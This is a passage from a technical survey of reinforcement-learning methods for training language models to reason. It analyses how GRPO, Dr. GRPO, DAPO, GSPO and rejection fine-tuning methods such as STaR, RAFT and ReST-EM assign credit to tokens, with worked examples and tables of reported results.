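*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by applying GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without a supervised stage first. Fixed rules rewarded correct final answers and use of the required format for the reasoning and answer. Training used no learned reward model or step scores. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, the accuracy of a single answer rose from 15.6% to 71.0% in the first published version of the results, and a majority vote over 64 answers reached 86.7%.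 Answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, and GRPO gave every token in an answer the same advantage.

### How uniform credit reaches single steps

Uniform credit is right on average over many samples. Within one group there is a more direct way to see how it picks out steps. Let $g_i$ be the sum of the token gradients of answer $i$, the direction that makes the whole answer more likely. With the leave-one-out baseline, a little algebra turns the group's update into an average over all pairs of answers:

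$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \Big(R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\Big)\,g_i \;=\; \underset{\text{pairs } i,j}{\mathrm{average}}\ \tfrac12\,(R_i-R_j)(g_i-g_j).$$

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that the GRPO gradient is a U-statistic, which is an average over all pairs, or over all subsets of some other fixed size.

Only pairs with unequal rewards contribute to the update. Each contributes the difference between its two answers, so whatever the answers share at the start cancels. A-right and A-slip both chose A after the same prompt, so comparing them does not affect that choice, but pushes the model towards the correct working and away from the slip. Comparing A-right with B-slip favours A over B. The example has four unequal pairs: two in which the answers make the same choice and two in which they make different ones.

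Counting by token gives the same result. The choice of A receives +1, +1 and −1 from the three answers that contain it, an average of +1/3, while the choice of B receives −1. The slip still lowers A's average, but the two successful answers outweigh it.

The cancellation is exact only up to the first token where two answers differ. After that, even a sentence that appears in both answers follows different text in each, so its gradient differs somewhat between them. Penalizing wrong answers can then also lower the probability of right ones. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that under GRPO the likelihood of correct answers sometimes barely rises during training and sometimes falls.

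### An implicit process reward

Sullivan and Koller (2025) formalized this pooling in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They split every answer in a group at each point where another answer diverges from it. Each segment's process reward, a score for an individual step, is the average final reward of all the answers that are identical up to the end of that segment. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation turns these rewards into step-level advantages. Sullivan and Koller prove that the training objective using these advantages equals GRPO's.

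The proof is short. Answers that share their text up to some token also share that token's probability and its gradient, so only the sum of their advantages matters. For the choice of A, 1 + 1 − 1 is the same as three times 1/3. If the two A-right answers have identical wording, the example gives these figures, with the true advantages divided by 0.5 to put them on the same scale:

| Stretch of text | Answers sharing it | Average reward | Implicit advantage | True advantage, rescaled |
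|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of A | 3 | 2/3 | +1/3 | +0.5 |
| Correct working after A | 2 | 1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Restating the right answer | 2 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Slip after A | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Choice of B | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The implicit advantage is cruder than the true advantage because it compares the average after a stretch with the average for the whole group, rather than with the value just before the stretch. It therefore estimates everything the answer has gained or lost since the prompt, so the restatement gets full credit for earlier work.

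The theorem requires a single update per batch, which removes the clipping, and equal weight in the loss for every token in the group. The DeepSeekMath run met the first condition. Later software commonly meets the second, but the original GRPO objective averages within each answer first. If the A-slip answer were half as long as the A-right ones, its tokens would count double, and the push on A would be 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this kind of unequal weighting as a systematic bias on shared opening tokens.

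How much the implicit reward matters depends on how much text the answers share. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics. With groups of six answers, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared opening, and with groups of 36, none did. However, two answers that begin with the same word are enough to count as a shared opening. The shared portion grew during training because the answers became more alike. Once an answer of several thousand tokens has diverged from all the others, the rest of it is credited only with the final score. The theorem only rewrites the sum, so it gives GRPO no new information about steps.

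### The flaw and the proposed fix

Sullivan and Koller use this view to criticise GRPO. A stretch that three answers share enters the loss three times. They give the example of six answers, three of which open with the same tokens and score 1, 0 and 0, while the others score 0.5 each. The group's mean is 0.42 and the shared opening's average is 0.33, so the opening gets an advantage of about −0.22, counted three times. Training then makes the beginning of the best answer in the group less likely. Their fix, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of answers that share it. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in GAE.)

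They first tested the fix on a toy task in which GPT-2 had to find one path through a small tree. The target path earned 1, paths that began like it earned a negative reward, and all others earned 0.7. With 250 training steps, λ-GRPO found the target path more often than GRPO in all six settings, including one where the rates were 75% and 0%. On real mathematics problems, it beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons across two small models, two penalty strengths and five benchmarks. For the model used in the overlap measurements, trained without a drift penalty, average accuracy was 55.8% with λ-GRPO and 48.4% with GRPO. But that model scored 51.8% before any training, so GRPO had made it worse in that setting and was a weak baseline. On the smallest benchmark, the margins of error were about nine points either way.

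The repeated counting is also probably not a flaw. The policy gradient is an average over the policy's own answers, so a common opening should count in proportion to how often the model writes it. Dividing by the count removes that proportion, and the update no longer follows the gradient of expected reward. The opening in the example becomes less likely because the current model usually fails after it, which is what a negative advantage means. λ-GRPO keeps the negative sign but reduces its weight. That may well help the model find a rare good continuation before the opening becomes too unlikely to be sampled, and the toy task rewards this. λ-GRPO would be better described as an attempt to encourage exploration than as a correction.

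### The gradient-rank measurement

Mishra and colleagues, in a workshop paper at the same conference, start from the same formula but conclude that GRPO does no credit assignment within a rollout. Both papers are correct, because Mishra and colleagues describe a single answer while the other paper describes the sum over a group. They disagree about how much the missing information matters.

Mishra and colleagues support their view with a measurement. They trained Nemotron-4B, a model from NVIDIA, on GSM8K with groups of 2, 4 and 8 answers. Every 50 updates they took each answer's contribution to the gradient of certain layers, stacked the contributions as the rows of a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how strongly the rows spread in each independent direction. The effective rank,

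$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_k \sigma_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2},$$

is roughly the number of directions that matter. It stayed near 2 for all three group sizes. They conclude that extra answers refine the same two directions without adding new ones, and that GRPO is poorly suited to learning which step matters.

The measurement does not support that conclusion. With two answers the matrix has only two rows, so its rank could not exceed two, and only the groups of four and eight are informative. Each row represents a whole answer, so even a method that assigned perfect credit to every token would produce one row per answer. Without running such a method for comparison, we cannot tell whether uniform credit causes the low rank. Mishra and colleagues only hypothesise about the cause, suggesting that answers to the same question have similar structures. Larger groups did speed up learning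 in their runs. The evidence comes from one model on one set of fairly easy problems.

They also argue that GRPO becomes biased when a task has several turns with a reward at each. Its baseline is the value at the start of the task, and its total includes rewards from earlier turns. The difference is a poor estimate of a single turn's advantage, but the expected gradient is unaffected because the past rewards and the value of the current state act as a baseline. The gradient estimate does become noisier as the number of turns grows.

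### Sharpening

Shao and colleagues also sampled $K$ answers to each test question from their trained model and computed two scores. Maj@K counts a question as solved if the most common answer is right, and Pass@K counts it if at least one answer is right. Training raised Maj@K but not Pass@K. They concluded that training had made correct answers more frequent among those the model could already produce, without improving its underlying ability. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) uses the current name for this effect, sharpening, which means that the model concentrates probability on solutions that were already readily available.

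Small experiments often show the pattern. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) reports an experiment on its authors' own checkpoints that cost about three dollars. Reinforcement learning had raised single-answer accuracy by 2.1 points, while the share of problems solved within 64 attempts had fallen from 0.667 to 0.633. Those fractions match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the fall may come down to one problem, though the book treats it as decisive.

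Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, made the question more precise in November 2026 by splitting the error rate of a single answer into four layers. Let $T$ be the sampling temperature, where a lower value makes the model favour its likeliest tokens. Then

$$\begin{aligned}1 - \text{pass@1}_{T=1} ={}& (\text{pass@1}_{0.6} - \text{pass@1}_{1}) + (\text{maj@16}_{0.6} - \text{pass@1}_{0.6}) \\ &+ (\text{pass@16}_{0.6} - \text{maj@16}_{0.6}) + (1 - \text{pass@16}_{0.6}).\end{aligned}$$

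The intermediate terms cancel, so the split is exact. Fan applied it to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after 150 steps of GRPO, on 500 problems from MATH.

| Layer of error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by a lower temperature | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| Removed by a majority vote | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Right answer sampled but outvoted | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| Right answer absent from 16 samples | 16.4% | 16.4% |
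| Total | 61.2% | 48.6% |

The whole gain is in the first two layers, and a user could have gotten most of it without training by lowering the temperature or taking a vote. Fan stresses that the third layer grew. That growth is only six problems out of 500, and I would not conclude much from it alone. On a harder set of competition problems, though, pass@16 also fell, from 0.567 to 0.537.

These results differ from DeepSeekMath's in the third layer, the gap between Pass@K and Maj@K. Shao and colleagues found that Maj@K rose while Pass@K stayed the same, so the gap must have shrunk, with right answers that used to lose the vote now winning it. In Fan's run, the majority vote got slightly worse. The DeepSeekMath run was far larger, with 64 answers per question where Fan used eight, so GRPO may be able to promote outvoted answers when it has enough samples. We can't infer much about R1-Zero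 from either result, because its jump on AIME was measured on single answers, and such jumps can have simple causes. Fan took a Qwen model with no instruction training from 9% to 63% on MATH in 25 steps, mainly because it stopped repeating the question.

Fan traces sharpening to the goal of training. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that the model's final answer is $a$, and $a^*$ the correct answer. The Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of a probability forecast, is $2q(a^*) - \sum_a q(a)^2$ in the form Fan uses. Rearranging gives

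$$q(a^*) = \tfrac12\,\text{Brier} + \tfrac12\sum_a q(a)^2.$$

The left side is the pass rate. The last term is half the probability that two sampled answers agree, so it rises whenever the model becomes more consistent, whether it is right or wrong. This does no harm for a single question, since both terms are highest when the model always gives the right answer. It does harm when the model cannot tell questions apart. Suppose 70% of some class of problems have the answer 5, and the other 30% contain a catch that makes the answer 7. A model that cannot detect the catch maximizes its pass rate by always answering 5, which is right 70% of the time. Answering 5 on a random 70% of the problems and 7 on the rest would be right only 58% of the time. But a model that always answers 5 never samples a correct answer to the problems with the catch, so it never gets a reward from which it could learn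 to detect the catch.

One remedy is to train on Pass@K. Matrenok and colleagues show that, with right-or-wrong rewards and a drift penalty, this has the same optimum as ordinary training with each question's reward multiplied by $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$, where $p^*$ is the model's final pass rate. For $k=4$, the multiplier is 2.9 at a pass rate of 0.1 and 0.004 at 0.9, so questions the model usually gets right have almost no effect on training. Fan's remedy deducts from each answer's reward the share of other answers in the group that agree with it, then restores the ordinary reward near the end of training. In simulations, this kept rare correct answers from disappearing, but Fan has not yet reported testing it on a language model.

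Both remedies change how training compares answers but still assign credit uniformly within each answer. Fan argues that finer credit would not help. Across five models, signals such as the model's uncertainty at a token were only slightly better than chance at identifying the steps that decided the result. Training only on the tokens where the reasoning could branch reached 59.0% on the MATH problems, compared with 64.1% for GRPO. That trial left tokens out of the update without estimating the value of any step, so it does not rule out methods that do. The 70/30 example is the stronger argument, because exact step values would reduce the noise but the policy that always answers 5 would still have the highest expected reward.

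## Length, difficulty and token weights in Dr. GRPO, DAPO and GSPO

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, but other operations also affect a token's weight in the update. GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length and the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and clipping can cut a token's weight to zero. These operations also assign credit, because they change how far each token's probability moves, though researchers usually call them normalization or stabilization. Dr. GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, all from 2025, still compare answers within a group but change these operations.

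### Dividing by answer length

GRPO gives each token of answer $i$ the weight $\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_i/|y_i|$, so it penalizes each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer a tenth as much as each token of a 100-token one. Suppose the B-slip answer from the running example is 1,000 tokens long and the other three are 100 tokens each. The weights below compare GRPO with a rule that treats all tokens equally, scaled so that an A-right token has weight 1.

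| Answer | Tokens | GRPO, per token | GRPO, whole answer | Equal weights, per token | Equal weights, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-right | 100 | +1 | +100 | +1 | +100 |
| A-right | 100 | +1 | +100 | +1 | +100 |
| A-slip | 100 | −1 | −100 | −1 | −100 |
| B-slip | 1,000 | −0.1 | −100 | −1 | −1,000 |

The model chose method B near the start, but GRPO cuts the penalty on that choice to a tenth because the model wrote so much afterwards.

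Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a length bias. It is a bias in the strict sense. With a fixed baseline $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-b}{|y|}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-b}{|y|}\Big],$$

so the update raises the expected value of $(R-b)/|y|$ instead of the expected reward. If $b$ is 0.5, a right answer is worth 0.005 at 100 tokens and 0.0005 at 1,000, and a wrong answer is worth −0.005 and −0.0005. Training then favours short right answers and long wrong ones.

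Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", divides every answer's summed loss by the same constant, such as the maximum answer length. It also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantage equals the leave-one-out advantage up to a constant factor. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing under GRPO but grew much less under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter and its accuracy was about the same. Their most prominent result, 43.3% on AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter model, has no matching GRPO run, so it doesn't measure the effect of Dr. GRPO's changes.

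Liu and colleagues suggest that the same bias partly explains why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer, but their measurements make a large effect unlikely. On 500 MATH questions, right answers averaged 621 characters before training and 4,965 after, while wrong answers went from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, although dividing by length should have made the right answers shorter. The comparison is rough because the questions the model still gets wrong after training are probably harder.

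The problem is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divided the loss by answer length, although PPO's formula includes no such division. They speculate that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every text block has the same length.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

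When one of eight sampled answers is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. Dr. GRPO subtracts only the mean, so the right answer gets an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong answer gets −0.125. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes these to about 2.65 and −0.38. When four of the eight are right, the advantages are ±0.5 under Dr. GRPO and ±1 under GRPO. The division therefore roughly triples the advantages in the first case but only doubles them in the second. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias because it increases the weight of very hard and very easy questions the most.

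*What Broke &amp; Why* describes GRPO as loudest about questions that are almost decided and nearly silent about contested ones. That is true of the multiplier but not of the update. Let $k$ of the $G$ answers be right, and let $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ be the average gradients of the right and wrong answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, set length and clipping aside and prove that the two updates are

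$$\text{GRPO: } \sigma\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-), \qquad \text{Dr. GRPO: } \sigma^2(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

If the difference between right and wrong answers is equally large in both groups, the one-in-eight group produces an update 66% as large as the even group's under GRPO and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO. Both methods learn most from questions whose sampled answers are evenly split between right and wrong, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation narrows the gap.

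The effect on a question with pass rate $p$ follows from the same formula. The gradients of right answers average $\nabla p/p$ and those of wrong answers average $-\nabla p/(1-p)$, so their difference averages $\nabla p/(p(1-p))$. In a large group, $\sigma$ is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the expected GRPO update is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

Dr. GRPO's expected update is $\nabla p$ times $(G-1)/G$, so it raises the plain pass rate. In small groups GRPO's extra weight is milder, because a group that contains no success, or no failure, contributes nothing. Bay and Yearick's exact sum over the possible values of $k$ gives these weights on $\nabla p$:

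| Pass rate | Weight, very large group | Weight, group of 8 | Groups of 8 with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.86 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.33 | 43% |
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 2.47 | 66% |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 2.61 | 92% |

With groups of eight answers, the weight never exceeds $\sqrt7 \approx 2.65$, which is the advantage of a right answer when the other seven are wrong. A very hard question therefore gets at most about 1.4 times the weight of one the model answers correctly half the time. Under the large-group formula, this ratio would have no upper limit.

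The main reason to keep the division is that it speeds up learning on hard questions. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 questions, each with a single parameter of its own, and trained those parameters for 150 steps with groups of eight answers. On the initially hardest quarter of the questions, the average pass rate reached 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. This gap is weak evidence about language models. Dr. GRPO takes smaller steps at every pass rate, so a higher learning rate would close some of it. The simulated questions also share no parameters, and weighting matters most when an update that helps one question harms another.

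One argument against dividing by the standard deviation is that if the aim of training is to answer as many questions as possible, a one-point gain in pass rate should count the same on every question. The division also favours nearly solved questions as much as nearly impossible ones. The Pass@K training described in the previous section raises the weight only on hard questions, which makes more sense if the purpose is to find rare solutions. On an easy question with seven answers marked right and one marked wrong, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65, so the division amplifies the error if the checker marked that answer wrong by mistake.

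Dropping the division also changes the scale of the update. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates that dropping it shrinks advantages nearly threefold for groups of eight, and that removing the length term enlarges the loss by a factor of 1,000 to 30,000. Someone who changes either term without retuning may be testing a different step size as well as a different assignment of credit.

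### Groups without signal and the DAPO ablation

If each of a group's $G$ answers is correct with probability $p$, the probability that they all score alike is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They found that 44% of groups of eight would carry no signal, and 17% even with groups of 64. A problem with a true pass rate of 1% fails 64 times in a row about half the time, so they overstate the result when they call the 11.2% of problems with 0 or 64 successes permanently silent.

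DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) replaces such groups. In *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University first trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model with plain GRPO and reached only 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same base. The researchers then added changes to GRPO one at a time.

| Training method | AIME 2024 |
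|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + leave truncated answers out of the loss | 36% |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + penalize excessive length gradually | 41% |
| + weight all tokens in a group equally | 42% |
| + replace groups without signal | 50% |

Each row includes all the changes above it, so we can't tell from the table what any change would do alone. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 points. Yu and colleagues averaged the score over 32 attempts at each question, but this doesn't remove the effect of chance in a single training run.

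Two of DAPO's changes concern answers cut off at the length limit. GRPO normally marks a truncated answer wrong, which makes every step in it less likely, including sound ones. The first change leaves these answers out of the loss, so they receive no credit or blame when the outcome is unknown. The later change adds a length penalty that is milder than marking the answer wrong. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at the limit of 20,480, so an 18,432-token answer loses 0.5.

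DAPO gives more credit to unlikely tokens by raising the upper clipping limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28. Under the usual limit, a token in a right answer with probability 0.01 stops earning credit once it reaches 0.012 in a round of updates, while a token with probability 0.9 could rise to 1 without reaching its limit. DAPO leaves the lower limit at 0.8 because a looser one would let training push token probabilities towards zero. Yu and colleagues report that the higher upper limit kept the model's answers more varied.

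The largest gain, eight points, came from what Yu and colleagues call dynamic sampling, in which the trainer keeps sampling until the batch contains only groups with both right and wrong answers. The rejected groups would have contributed nothing to the update, and a question enters the batch as often as it produces a mixed group, so the relative weights of questions stay the same on average. Dynamic sampling mainly ensures that each update averages over a full batch of useful groups, much as a larger batch would. Comparing training with and without it is therefore partly a comparison of more samples with fewer.

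Yu and colleagues found that the extra samples hardly changed total training time, because the few longest answers dominated the time spent generating. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, reports a larger slowdown. Under GRPO, 15.75% of its groups had no signal. Dynamic sampling removed these groups and improved the correlation with the true scores by less than 0.01, but needed 1.87 times as many samples and about 40% more time per pass through the data. The paper's final version uses GRPO.

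### Long answers under equal token weights

DAPO's equal token weights remove the bias between long and short answers to the same question, but they let long answers dominate the update. In the table with the 1,000-token B-slip, the whole-answer weights add up to zero under GRPO but to −900 under equal weights. *EviRover* (2026) objects that equal weighting undoes the centering of the advantages and concentrates the update on a few very long answers. *SPO++* (2026) measures the imbalance as the covariance of length and advantage, divided by the mean length. For the four answers in the table, this is −225/325, or −0.69 per token.

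The imbalance adds noise but no bias, because it comes only from the choice of baseline. *SPO++* reduces the imbalance by subtracting an average reward weighted by answer length. In the example, that average is 200/1,300, or about 0.15, so each token in a correct answer gets +0.85 and each token in a wrong answer gets −0.15 before rescaling. If an answer's squared gradient grows roughly in proportion to its length, this average is close to the minimum-variance baseline.

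Results with equal token weights are mixed. Yu and colleagues gained only one point on AIME from them but found training more stable. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026), which tests them outside ordinary left-to-right generation, also reports fewer spikes in the loss. But *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that when training agents, equal token weights could make the later stages unstable if a batch contained many long failures. Its system splits one run of a task into several samples, so averaging per sample would favour runs that produce more samples. It instead pools the tokens of each run and gives every run equal weight, which allows some length bias in return for stability.

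### Clipping a token or a whole answer

PPO and GRPO apply clipping, which can remove a token's gradient, to each token separately. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, blame this in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* for training collapses that they could not reverse even by returning to an earlier checkpoint. The problem was worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same text. A token's probability and its ratio $\rho_t$ can then jump for reasons that have little to do with the reward. The team had previously worked around this by reusing the old model's choice of experts during the updates.

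GSPO replaces the token ratios with a single ratio for the whole answer:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

GSPO's sequence-level ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Zheng and colleagues clipped it to between 0.9997 and 1.0004. This narrow range still allows the total probability of a 1,000-token answer to rise by a factor of about 1.5 before the ratio reaches the upper limit.

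Suppose one token in a right answer of 1,000 tokens has doubled in probability since sampling and the rest have not changed. GRPO clips that token and still credits the other 999. Under GSPO the ratio is $2^{1/1000} \approx 1.0007$, which exceeds the limit, so GSPO clips the whole answer and no token receives credit. If the answer were 10,000 tokens long, the ratio would be only 1.00007, and GSPO would credit every token, including the one that doubled.

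In Zheng and colleagues' comparison on the 30-billion-parameter model, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but still reached higher accuracy with the same compute. It also trained stably without the mixture-of-experts workaround. They argue that GRPO misuses importance sampling because it corrects each token with a ratio from a single sample, whereas an answer-level ratio matches the answer-level reward. This argument is weaker than the experimental result, because averaging over a batch can make up for having one sample per position, and GSPO's ratio is not a proper correction either. If an answer has become 1.5 times as likely, the correct factor is 1.5, but GSPO uses 1.0004.

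GSPO's benefit seems to come from clipping, its rule for dropping answers. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a model of the same size with this clipping, both with and without the ratio as a multiplier, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. The ratio stays so close to 1 that multiplying by it could have little effect.

GRPO's token ratios measure how much each token's probability has changed since sampling, not which step earned the reward. Replacing them with a single ratio, as GSPO does, therefore gives up control over individual tokens but loses no information about their value. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) nonetheless objects that a single ratio obscures credit for individual tokens, and *HISPO* (2026) that it treats a whole chain of reasoning as one unit. GSPO's published objective keeps GRPO's division by answer length,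 so it does not remove the length bias.

### Comparisons under matched conditions

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare such choices, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They fitted a curve to each run's pass rate as compute increased, to separate how fast a method learns from the ceiling it approaches. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group, dividing it by that of the whole batch and not dividing it at all performed about equally. The loss average that reached the highest ceiling pooled the tokens of each question's answers and gave every question equal weight.

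The treatment of ratios made a larger difference. GSPO and the CISPO method both reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO's clipping. CISPO caps the ratio that multiplies a token's gradient but never removes the gradient, so a rare token whose probability has already risen a lot still receives credit. The ratios are also sensitive to rounding. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision, which brings the probabilities computed by the generating and training programs closer together, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

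The methods ranked differently on agent tasks. In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mainly used 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on tasks such as simulated housework and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and tuned each method separately. Training collapsed with tolerant clipping, the family that includes CISPO, and improved steadily with GSPO's answer-level clipping. Their method, SAMPO, combines answer-level clipping with dynamic sampling and finer advantages, and beat GRPO by 25.2% on average. For an 8-billion-parameter model answering open-ended questions, *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports scores of 45.2 for DAPO, 44.3 for GSPO and 42.4 for CISPO on the medical benchmark HealthBench. This is nearly the reverse of the order on mathematics, though the gaps are small.

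Some of the disagreement may come from tuning. On the housework task, GSPO's success rate rose by 3.4 points when Wang and colleagues first tightened its clipping range, then fell by 9.9 points when they tightened it again. DAPO's rose by 22 points when they allowed three attempts instead of two to find a group with mixed results.

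## Training only on the best answers in RAFT and its relatives

GRPO and the variants in the previous section make right answers more likely and wrong answers less likely. An older family of methods, called rejection fine-tuning or rejection sampling, discards the wrong answers instead. The trainer samples answers from the model, scores them, trains the model to reproduce the good ones using the same loss as ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and repeats the process with the improved model. In the running example, the two A-right answers get weight 1, and A-slip and B-slip get weight 0.

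### STaR, RAFT and ReST-EM

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The model wrote out its reasoning and one answer to each training question, always choosing the most likely next token. If the answer was wrong, the model tried again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. The researchers kept every piece of reasoning that ended in the right answer, removed the hints, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the result. The fine-tuned model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J trained to answer directly. When the training loop didn't use hints, the score was 68.8%.

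*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) replaced PPO with the loop in training from human preferences. RAFT, short for "reward ranked fine-tuning", samples 8 to 32 answers to each prompt and keeps only the one that a learned reward model scores highest. It does this even if all the answers are poor, so the weights depend on rank and not on the scale of the reward. On a dialogue task with LLaMA-7B, RAFT reached an average reward of 2.29, compared with 2.08 for the best PPO run in the main comparison. However, memory limits meant that the PPO runs trained only small adapter matrices, while RAFT updated the whole model. PPO needs four models in memory at once, whereas RAFT can load one at a time.

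Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (*Beyond Human Data*, 2023) introduced ReST-EM and tested it on Google's PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions for each mathematics problem and 64 for each programming problem, and kept up to ten correct solutions per problem.

| Method | Answers per question | What it keeps | Model it fine-tunes each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, March 2022 | One, plus one with a hint if the first is wrong | Right answers | The original model |
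| RAFT, April 2023 | 8 to 32 | The highest-scoring answer | The current model |
| ReST-EM, December 2023 | 32 or 64 | Up to ten right answers | The original model |

RAFT resamples after every batch of about 2,000 prompts, while ReST-EM resamples only after working through the whole training set, and runs for only two or three rounds. Resampling helped ReST-EM on MATH, where the largest PaLM 2 model reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. On the smaller programming dataset, test results fell in the second round, probably because the model overfitted.

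None of these methods checks the reasoning, so a wrong step gets the same weight as a sound one if the final answer is correct. On CommonsenseQA's five-choice questions, guessing is right about 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at higher temperatures produced more right answers with bad reasoning, and that training on these made the model worse. Singh and colleagues sampled at a higher temperature, but rejected STaR's hints because they produced too many right answers with wrong reasoning. The two groups may have differed on temperature because of their models and tasks, since a 6-billion-parameter model answering simple questions can more easily be right by accident.

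### Refitting on success

Weights of 1 and 0 look like the crudest possible credit, but imitating right answers until the model fits them gives each step its own credit. With enough samples, the kept answers follow the old policy conditioned on success:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)}{p},$$

where $p$ is the old pass rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a single step $a$ that leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ becomes

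$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{V(s')}{V(s)}.$$

Each step's probability is multiplied by the value after it over the value before it. The three-step problem gives these figures:

| Step | Value before | Value after | Factor | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Choose B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
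| Correct working after A | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Slip after A | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Restate a right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The factors are multiplied together, whereas advantages are added. For A-right, the product is 1.5 × 1.33 × 1 = 2, which is one over the pass rate. The restatement has a factor of 1, so it gets no credit, and this doesn't require estimating a value.

Singh and colleagues derive the same target from expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between weighting data and refitting a model. For any distribution $q$ over the right answers to a question,

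$$\log p_\theta \;\ge\; \sum_{y\ \text{right}} q(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y)},$$

with equality when $q$ is the current policy conditioned on success. The refit raises the right-hand side, so an exact refit cannot lower the pass rate on that training question. This guarantee does not extend to test questions or to a refit on a few samples. The two kept answers in the example both chose A, so a model that fitted them exactly would choose A every time instead of three times in four.

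The formula also explains why STaR uses hints. If the model never solves a question, there are no correct samples to train on. A model that has seen the answer can produce reasoning that leads to it, which approximates a sample from the policy conditioned on success. The approximation may be poor, since the model may justify a known answer differently from how it would have found it.

### Counting answers or counting questions

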